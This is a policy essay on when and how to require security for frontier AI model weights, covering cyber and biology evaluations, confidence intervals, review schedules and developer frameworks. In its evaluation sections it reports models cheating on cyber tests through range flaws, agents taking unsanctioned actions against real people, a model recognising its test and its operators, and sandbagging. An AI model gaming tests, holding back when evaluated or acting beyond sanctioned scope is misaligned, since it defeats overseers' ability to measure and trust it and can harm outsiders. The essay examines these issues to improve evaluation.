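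In April 2026 AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the range three times, the first time any model had done so, and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Partial scores matter in deciding which models to protect from theft, because a thief with one competent hacker could have that person take over wherever the model gets stuck.

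Testers have to read the records of the attempts before anyone trusts the count. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test equipment may show skill at hacking, but it has not shown that it can do what the threshold describes. Such tests are also hazardous. In one comparison of two ranges, with seven models and 122 runs, AISI found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

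The last step is the verdict, which should go no further than the test supports. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. The test range had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. If the threshold is the ability to take over networks of that kind, and no downloadable model has that ability, Mythos Preview should be designated. If the threshold concerns well-defended networks, this test cannot show whether the model meets it.

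### How much ten attempts can prove

Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30 percent, but with so few attempts the estimate is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval, which covers the true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7 to 65 percent. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed the cyber range in six of ten attempts, which gives an interval of about 26 to 88 percent.

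The two intervals overlap so much that results from this range alone can't establish that the newer checkpoint was better. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45 percent, a gap of three or more successes would still occur in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. AISI also had evidence from Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the newer checkpoint completed in three of ten attempts and the earlier one had never completed.

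Showing that a model lacks an ability takes many attempts. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time will fail *n* times in a row with probability 0.9^n. For ten attempts that is 35 percent, so ten straight failures are compatible with a one-in-ten success rate. The probability first falls below 5 percent at 29 failures, where it is 4.7 percent. A tester therefore needs 29 straight failures to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the success rate is below 10 percent. If the model succeeds once, the tester needs 46 attempts in total. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 straight failures.

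Even a 10 percent success rate may be too high to ignore. A thief who tries 22 similar networks at that rate gets into at least one about nine times out of ten, unless early failures alert the other defenders.

Cost does not justify stopping at ten runs. On a harder range that AISI used later in 2026, the median successful run by OpenAI's newest model cost $168, so 29 such runs would cost about $4,900. Failed runs may cost more because they tend to use the whole budget, but the total would still be tiny compared with the cost of training or securing a model.

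All these figures come from one range. Repeated attempts on it don't show how a model would do on a network with different weaknesses, and a single obstacle can stop a model every time. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that lead to the industrial ones. AISI noted that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. An official who counted the failures without reading the records would have wrongly taken them as strong statistical evidence that it was.

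### When a model solves everything

A test no longer measures how capable models are once they solve nearly all of it. AISI uses a set of narrower hacking tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert 12 hours, to estimate the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. It allows only 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over the years. Even with that limit, the newer Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate the estimate.

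Whether a perfect test score is enough to classify a model depends on where the threshold is set. If the threshold is the ability to complete eight-hour hacking tasks, a model that solves every task up to 12 hours long has clearly crossed it, and no harder test is needed. If the threshold is the ability to hack networks with competent defenders, a perfect score on undefended machines doesn't show whether the model has crossed it. The usual remedy is to build a harder test, but that takes months.

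AISI spent five months on a range called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range imitates a research company with separate networks for offices, administrators and laboratories, and its machines have automated protection. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberate route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models started with a network connection and no login details, and had to recover the stored form of an administrator's password in the research network.

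On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved the simulation the first time it tested them. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs give a confidence interval of about 74 to 100 percent for the success rate, so a small number of runs is enough here. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that researchers took the results to support the view that both models meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for hacking.

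The test was easier than AISI had intended. A mistake in the range's router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. No human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off for technical reasons. Other conditions held the models back, and Help Net Security notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guiding it could have improved the results. Some conditions therefore raised the results and others lowered them, by unknown amounts, so an official cannot assume that the effects cancel out. The network also had no cloud services, which is unusual, but Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it may have been more secure than many real networks.

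Whether a model meets a capability threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Less than three months later, the same model solved a range that AISI also describes as hardened. Both findings may well be correct, since the testers used different targets. But a rule covering any model "able to compromise hardened networks" would apply to GPT-6 Astra based on AISI's result and not based on Irregular's. A usable threshold therefore has to name the protections that a model must overcome. Irregular's results also suggest that these should include detection, since Astra was about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding it (52 against 51 percent).

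Some critics doubt that scores on such tests mean much outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* mentions the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This argument is fair when applied to release but weaker when applied to theft, because OpenAI launched the model with safeguards and on servers where it could monitor users.

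### A biology test with real people

In biology, the model gives advice but a person has to do the work, so test scores indicate real harm less directly. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory procedures. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work.

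Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. To succeed, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent) did all three.

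The trial could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, but the trial produced only nine successes in total. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected it only about 36 percent of the time. The interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

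The AI group did better on growing cells, 68.8 percent to 55.3 percent, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of significance. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The AI group had problems that a written benchmark does not measure. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences, which a beginner is unlikely to notice. Forty percent of the group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

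A summary of AISI's work by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology is more alarming. According to the summary, AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond their reach. Both accounts can be right, because a model may help with individual tasks, as the cell results suggest, without getting many beginners through the whole sequence.

An official could not use the trial to clear a current model, because the participants used models from mid-2025 and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is also hard to apply to theft because its participants were beginners. An organisation able to steal well-guarded weights can usually hire trained biologists, who would notice a wrong sequence and know what to ask next. Beginners would get the weights only if the thief sold or published them.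 A biology test designed to assess the risk from theft should therefore include both trained people and beginners, and compare each group with a similar group that uses the best downloadable model. The trial did not make this comparison, because its control group had no AI.

### Models that recognise a test or hold back

Some models can work out that they are in a test. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent in a sealed test environment with countermeasures to stop it working this out. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. In its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness limits what its tests of the model's behaviour can show.

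A test of ability is still valid if the model knows the network is simulated, as long as it attacks as hard as it can. The danger is that a model recognises the test and deliberately does worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score could then be far below what it can do, and might be zero.

Holding back on tests matters for theft only if the thief could get more out of the model than the testers did. This is quite possible, because a model might hold back only when it detects a test, and the thief's computers would not look like one. Or the thief might spend several months training the reluctance away, while the testers had only two weeks. The best precaution is to give the testers the same means, above all permission to fine-tune the model on worked solutions. A little of this training may bring out an ability the model already has, but it can also teach new skills, so a good result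 afterwards doesn't prove that the model was holding back.

Testers can also look for inconsistent scores. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, testers have reason to suspect sandbagging when a model programs very well but fails at simple hacking. AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise published in December 2025, but an official would be unwise to base a designation on any one of them.

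A model can also score low simply because its developer didn't test it thoroughly. A developer that would have to pay for SL4 protection if the model scored high has little reason to search hard for the last few successes. A modest token budget and a standard set of tools are enough to lower the score, even if nobody cheats.

### What a safety margin can repair

A safety margin, which means drawing the line below the level of ability that causes concern, works well against chance variation in test results. Suppose an authority considers a model dangerous if it completes a certain range at least half the time, and designates every model whose confidence interval reaches 50 percent. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts is designated, because its interval extends to 65 percent. If the developer pays for 30 attempts and the model succeeds in nine, the rate is still 30 percent, but the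 interval now ends at about 49 percent and the model is not designated. This rule gives developers a useful incentive to test more thoroughly.

A margin can also allow for progress between tests if the authority has a decent estimate of the pace. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Over half a year, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.7 at the slower pace and 2.4 at the faster one, so a margin based on the November estimate would have been too small within three months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

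A margin doesn't help when the size of the error is unknown. If a model solves every task, its true ability could be slightly or vastly above its score. If a model is sandbagging, the authority could be sure of catching it only by setting the threshold at zero, which would designate every model. A margin also can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Lowering the threshold on a written biology exam would bring in many more models without making the exam better at predicting who can produce a virus.

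A wider margin also puts more harmless models under expensive protection, so it should be no wider than the known errors justify. For the remaining cases, the authority needs fixed rules about who bears the burden of proof. It could treat a perfect score as crossing the threshold unless the developer produces a harder test that the model fails. It could also refuse to count 29 failures as a pass unless the testers had the model without its safeguards, a budget matching the thief's, and permission to fine-tune.

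## When to decide, review and withdraw a designation

The practical approach is for an authority to decide on designation several times over a model's life, correcting earlier decisions as better evidence arrives. A decision made before training has to rely on a forecast, but waiting for tests of the finished model may leave late checkpoints for weeks under whatever security the developer already had.

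| Moment | Evidence | What a decision can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Computing budget, test results of earlier models, the developer's forecast | Protection for every checkpoint, if the facilities already exist |
| Checkpoints | Short automated tests | Tighter controls for the rest of the run |
| Finished model | Full tests without safeguards | Confirming, changing or lifting the earlier decision |
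| Later upgrade | New tests with the added training, tools or computing power | A higher level for a model that has become more dangerous |
| Retirement | Comparison with downloadable models; a list of remaining copies | An end to protection, if theft would no longer add much |

Checkpoint tests are harder to interpret than tests of a finished model. A checkpoint from pre-training has had little training in following instructions or using tools, so it may fail a hacking test that the finished model would pass. A thief could add that training, so testers should briefly fine-tune a checkpoint before they test it.

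The results may also come too late. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a 42-day run, a test takes five days and moving the work to a more secure cluster takes 30. A worrying result from the day-7 checkpoint would then lead to better protection only on day 42, when pre-training ends. Checkpoint tests are therefore most useful for controls that a developer can tighten within days, such as cutting the list of people with access or deleting spare copies.

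Developers may sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code requires signatories to run light tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose, such as after a certain time or amount of training computation. They must also make a full assessment at least before putting the model on the market, and earlier if the light tests give reason to.

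Some methods improve a model without changing its weights, such as better software around the model or more computing power for each answer. A thief could use them on a stolen copy, so the authority should reconsider the designation when such methods appear, even if the developer has not adopted them.

### Protecting a model on a forecast

A provisional designation requires protection before the authority knows what the model can do, and the authority confirms or lifts the requirement after testing. The authority can forecast the model's abilities starting from the developer's previous model. Suppose that model completes hacking tasks that take a human expert six hours, the threshold for designation is 12 hours, and the next model will be ready five months later. The new model should complete tasks of about nine hours if task length doubles every eight months, as AISI first estimated, or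 about twelve and a half hours at AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months. An unusually large computing budget would be a reason to expect more.

The authority can't know which rate will hold, so it has to compare the cost of protecting a harmless model with the cost of leaving a dangerous one exposed. Provisional protection is worth its cost if:

q × r × H > C

Here *q* is the probability that the model will cross the threshold, *r* is how much the protection reduces the probability of theft before the test results arrive, *H* is the harm if a model that crosses the threshold is stolen, and *C* is the extra cost of protecting the model until the results arrive.

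Suppose three months of protection cost $50 million and reduce the probability of theft by five percentage points, and the theft of a model that crosses the threshold would do $10 billion of harm. Protection is then worth its cost if the model has more than a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold. At 10 percent, the policy would break even even though nine out of ten provisional designations would be false alarms. If the theft would do only $2 billion of harm, the break-even chance would be 50 percent.

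These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of *r* or *H*. But the authority can lift a mistaken designation, whereas nobody can recall stolen weights. This justifies acting on a fairly low probability, but there should still be a minimum, because a mistaken designation can delay a developer by months in a competitive market.

The authority can estimate *q* better from developers' forecasts than by guessing. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Developers have some reason to choose a late date, so officials should compare past estimates with what happened.

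A provisional designation also needs a rule for late testing. If the designation lapses after a fixed period, a developer can escape it by delaying the tests. If it lasts until the authority is satisfied, slow officials can hold up a harmless model. A reasonable compromise is to keep the designation in force until the developer submits complete test results, then give the authority 30 days to confirm or lift it.

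### GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra

OpenAI made two such decisions about its own models in 2026. Its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for hacking capability, High and Critical. In late 2025, before either decision, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below High but expected its models to cross that threshold soon. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* placed the next coding model below High as well.

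On 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, though it had no definitive evidence that it had. The earlier forecast had therefore given OpenAI a few months' warning. OpenAI would have had no warning under a rule that waited for one model to cross the threshold before protecting the next. This is only modest evidence for forecasting, because when models improve this fast, a prediction that they will cross a threshold "in the near future" is hard to get wrong.

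The public could easily have misunderstood the decision. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex the company's first model that "hits 'high'" on the same day that OpenAI's announcement said the evidence was not definitive. An authority should label such a designation as provisional and list the remaining tests, or people will mistake a precaution for a finding. The case is a better precedent for when to act than for how to protect weights, because the measures in OpenAI's announcement, such as monitoring and special access for trusted users, mainly concern release.

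Astra is more relevant to theft. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model was Critical. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and expert advice. It announced stronger protection and encryption for the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

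On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a part of the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

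OpenAI therefore imposed the stricter security 25 days before it settled the classification, which is how a provisional designation should work. But it could have started sooner. It had to pause work that fell short of the new requirements, so some work on Astra had presumably been going on under weaker ones. According to Fortune, the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol had been involved in the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After that, an authority would have had good grounds to designate any stronger successor without waiting for its test results.

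The pause delayed work and required extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments. The company estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August.

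These costs are probably higher than protection against theft alone would have required. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach, and much of the new monitoring was meant to stop its own models from attacking other systems. Isolated networks help with both problems, so readers can't work out the cost of addressing each one from the published figures.

### What the EU Code requires

Signatories of the European Commission's Code must protect a model throughout its life, until they publish its weights or securely delete them. The duty therefore covers checkpoints and retired models whose weights the developer keeps. Protection may increase in stages as the model's capabilities grow.

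Each developer defines a Security Goal, which names the attackers that its security must stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The goal must also take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. Developers should therefore act on forecasts, but they make those forecasts themselves, so a developer that does not expect a foreign intelligence service to attack can leave such services out of its goal.

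The Code is more specific about the security measures. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, prevent copying to devices they do not manage, and allow physical access only to staff who need it.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for starting with general principles and adding specific rules later, on the grounds that safety practices are still developing, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators lack expertise and information. But it also says regulators and outside parties should oversee developers closely, because developers' incentives differ from the public interest.

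The timing of the Code's reports makes such oversight harder. A developer must complete its general safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the AI Act's conditions, and give officials access to it soon afterwards. But the developer need not send officials the report on that model, including its Security Goal, until the model goes on the market, when its checkpoints may already be months old.

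The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone may download. This is sensible as a rule about theft, but it doesn't specify which capabilities count. Suppose a closed model is worse than the best open one at mathematics and writing but twice as good at breaking into networks. It might be inferior on an average of all tests, and therefore exempt, although a thief would gain a great deal from it. The Code says signatories should interpret it in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, which favours comparing the dangerous capabilities one by one.

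The exemption makes less sense for tampering, because a better open model doesn't reduce the harm from a backdoor in a closed model that thousands of companies use.

### How long a closed model stays ahead

How long a model is worth protecting from theft depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

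AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open models trail the frontier by four to seven months in hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests. AISI also did not try to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

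The two organisations report opposite trends in the gap, but both may be right because they measure different abilities over different periods. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability has narrowed. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the general gap has widened slightly since October 2025, from an earlier estimate of three months. An authority should therefore track the lag in the ability that led to the designation.

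We cannot tell from either estimate when open models will match the newest closed ones. AISI says its result does not show whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests they may take longer. The Decoder reports that the open model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, and could not complete the hardest stages of ExploitBench.

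Both lags are also measured from one model's release to another's, but the weights exist before release. If a thief copies a model two months before its release and an open model matches it four months after, the thief has had the model for six months before anyone could download an equivalent.

### Whether a few months are worth protecting

No government should build an SL5 data centre just to protect one model's weights. The strongest security costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, and within months anyone can download a model similar to the one it protected. A critic could conclude that designations are pointless, and for any single model that argument is right.

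A secure facility would protect a series of models. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and each needs protection for ten months, from the start of training until an open model has caught up and the authority has confirmed it. The developer then has three or four models under protection at any time. If open models took a year longer to catch up, it would have seven or eight. A shorter lag reduces the number of models to guard, but the facility would always have at least the newest one to protect, because no open model would have matched it yet.

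According to AISI, the lead also gives defenders time to prepare while they have access to the best closed models and attackers do not have free copies. The US telecommunications agency NTIA calls this interval a "policymaking runway" and points out that once an open model has a capability, it may be impossible to remove that capability from circulation. Four months is enough to find and repair many software flaws. A thief who takes the weights before release eliminates the lead, at least for himself. How much this matters depends on whether defenders use the time.

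The lag also depends partly on security. If someone steals a leading model and publishes it, the lag for that model falls to zero. The critic therefore can't assume that a lag measured while developers kept their best weights private would stay the same if they stopped protecting those weights.

A stolen model could also help a rival build its next one. The rival could study it directly or use it to write training data without account limits. The Kimi K3 result suggests this might help more than distillation through an ordinary account. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. Distillation could have this effect because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a rival that trains on their answers gets few good examples. A rival with the weights could remove the refusals and produce as many examples as it wanted. Nobody has measured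 how many months this would save, so it is a weaker reason for protection than the lead itself.

These replies justify designating models that are clearly ahead of any downloadable model. They give little reason to designate a closed model that an open one has nearly matched, unless the worry is sabotage.

### A review every three months

The lag is only a few months, so an annual review would leave many models under protection long after their theft had stopped mattering. The Code requires developers to update their reports on their most capable marketed models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Six months is still rather slow for deciding whether to withdraw a designation, and three months would be better.

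Suppose a developer begins training on 1 January under a provisional designation. The authority confirms it on 1 May, and the developer releases the model on 1 June. If an open model catches up four months after release, on 1 October, the next review is on 1 November whether reviews happen every three months or every six. By then the model has had ten months of protection, five of them before release. If the open model instead takes seven months, it catches up on 1 January. Protection can then end on 1 February with three-monthly reviews, but not until 1 May with six-monthly reviews.

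On average, a model keeps its designation for half a review interval after an open model has caught up with it. That is six weeks if reviews happen every three months, and three months if they happen every six. At the earlier figure of $50 million for three months of protection, the three-month cycle saves about $25 million per model compared with the six-month one. Monthly reviews would in theory save more, but testers need several weeks to examine a new open model properly, and developers cannot keep rebuilding their security arrangements.

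The authority should immediately review whether a model needs more protection if its developer gives it substantial new training or someone finds a much better way to use it. A developer can also ask for an early review when a strong open model appears, but only once that model's weights are available. An announcement that a company will publish them is not enough, because a thief cannot download them yet.

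The authority should set the conditions for withdrawal in advance. NTIA recommended that the US government monitor open models using a set of indicators, each with a threshold and possible responses. The same approach works here, with the difference between the closed and open models as the indicator. The authority would compare the two on every dangerous ability that led to the designation, giving both the same tools and amount of fine-tuning.

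A small test can easily make unequal models look the same. Suppose a closed model succeeds in 24 of 30 attempts and an open model succeeds in 20 of 30. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from the open model being about 9 percentage points better to its being about 35 points worse. If an authority lifted the designation because it had found no significant difference, it would reward the developer for the test being small.

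It is safer to require evidence that the open model is at most, say, 10 points worse. If both models really succeed 80 percent of the time, showing this takes about 123 attempts with each. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long run on a simulated network with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so the comparison would cost about $16,000, far less than continuing to protect a model that no longer needs it.

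A mistaken withdrawal is harder to correct than a mistaken designation, because the authority can restore protection but cannot retrieve copies that thieves made in the meantime. When in doubt, the authority should keep the designation until the next review, which extends protection by at most three months.

Even when an open model has clearly caught up with a closed one, the authority should check whether anyone still relies on the closed model. If so, the authority can lift the controls against copying the weights, but should keep the controls against tampering until the developer retires the model.

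## Choosing how much security each model needs

A designation has to name a security level, since "protect this model" could mean anything from good office practice to an isolated building with guards. A workable method is to identify who would try to steal the model, then pick the lowest of RAND's five security levels that would stop them. The model's abilities matter mainly because they determine who would want to steal it.

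Suppose a model finds flaws in company networks somewhat better than anything people can download. It needs at least SL3, because a crime syndicate could make money with it. A leading intelligence service probably wouldn't use one of its best operations to steal a copy, because it already employs people who can do this work. Now suppose that a year later the same developer has a model that can do most of the work of an AI research team. Its weights may be worth more to a state that has fallen behind in AI than anything else that state could steal. The authority should then expect a top-priority operation and set the level at SL5.

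Choosing a security level is harder for biological risks, because the people most likely to misuse a model often could not steal it themselves. A few amateurs would not get past decent corporate security, but they could use a copy that a foreign intelligence service stole and then let leak. An authority that considers only the final misuser will therefore set the security level too low.

### How Anthropic pairs abilities with security

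Some developers have written pairings like these into their own safety policies. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, sets out both what the company plans to do on its own and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control of outside software and updates |
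| Stand in for the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3, covering more uses of the model | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", depending on the likely attackers |
| Carry out serious sabotage, if it had such a goal, in places that rely on it heavily | Report on the model's abilities, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the model will not do so; no level for theft |
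| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Research projects on extreme security; logs of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

SL4 appears only in the last column, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting. It argues that if one careful developer paused to build better protection, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace of development. It makes an exception if it has, or will soon have, a model that automates AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay development until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. That case may be rare. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that leading US companies are often only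 a few months apart.

Despite the similar names, ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own, and it covers filters on what users may ask as well as the security of the weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic first applied it to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard by amending a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-influenced insiders, according to its online version history (Anthropic, 2026). The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated state-influenced insiders. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 has to stop, so meeting ASL-3 does not show that a developer meets SL3.

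The last row of the table is the most disputable. Anthropic wants developers to argue that theft would not help even users backed by top-tier states, but it suggests SL4, which is meant to stop most of those states' standard operations. A model that automates AI research would attract their best operations. Thiergart and colleagues call an AI company approaching fully automated AI research a "primary use case" for SL5. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success at AI safety would involve, also argued that AI able to speed up AI research more than fivefold needs at least SL5.

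Part of the difference may come from a political assumption. Anthropic would require security against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime, and would let countries within such a regime stop treating each other as threats. SL4 might be enough if all the leading cyber powers joined, but until they do, SL5 better fits Anthropic's own description of the attacker. The question could become practical soon, because Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that its systems could plausibly reach this threshold as early as the start of 2027.

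Other developers have responded to similar dangers with quite different security. Nevo found that, in 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for these dangers and OpenAI had made no concrete commitment.

### Wording that nobody can measure

A rule that pairs a threshold with a security requirement works only if outsiders can tell when a model has crossed the threshold and whether the security is in place. In Anthropic's table, the first threshold depends on what counts as "significantly" helping, and the security requirement depends on whether an argument is "strong". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company promises a good argument and also decides what a good argument is. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's and that third parties should ideally judge whether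 the arguments are adequate.

The threshold for automated research is easier to measure. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they otherwise would and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81. The speedup can be expressed as a number, although people could still disagree about what caused it.

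*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Companies also tended to commit to developing protective measures later instead of specifying them in advance. This is a serious weakness for security, because a company that starts designing an isolated network when its model crosses a threshold will finish long after a thief could have copied the weights.

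These scores are low partly because the study compares AI companies with aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to write their rules. The scoring involves judgement and is based on written policies, so a company with good security but a vague policy would score badly. The study also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could have written considerably better policies at the time.

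Stelling and colleagues favour if-then rules, in which a measured level of risk triggers a measured level of protection. For hacking, a rule might apply to any model that, without its safeguards, completes a named test network in half its attempts when no downloadable model can. The developer would then have to keep every copy of the weights behind hardware that caps outgoing data at a stated speed. An auditor could check both the test results and the protection. Vague wording weakens laws that rely on company policies. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

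### Security in proportion to the harm of theft

US law now contains a general principle for setting the level of security, but only for military purchases. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and to make contractors follow it by amending the department's purchasing rules or taking similar action. Security must be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of a system "being stolen or tampered with". This is the right basis for a designation because it depends on what a thief or saboteur could do, not on how much computing power the model took to train.

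The framework must prioritize the most capable AI systems, which may interest attackers most. Its strictest requirements must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes the computers the US government uses for intelligence and military command. Congress did not tie these tiers to RAND's levels or define "highly capable", so the Secretary has to use risk assessments and threat reports to decide where each tier begins.

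Congress also worried that the requirements could be too demanding. The Secretary must weigh their security benefits against the harm of slowing AI development and deployment. Where practicable, the requirements should fit each company's task, so that a company that only hosts a model does not take on every duty of the company that trained it. The framework should also build on security rules that defence contractors already follow.

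The main limit of Section 1513 is that it covers only AI that the department acquires and the companies that develop, deploy, store or host it under contract. Suppose a developer sells the department last year's model while training a much stronger one for other customers. The section covers the old model's weights, source code, training data and methods, but not the new weights unless the department acquires that model too, even though a foreign intelligence service would much rather have the new ones. A developer with no defence contracts has no duties under the section.

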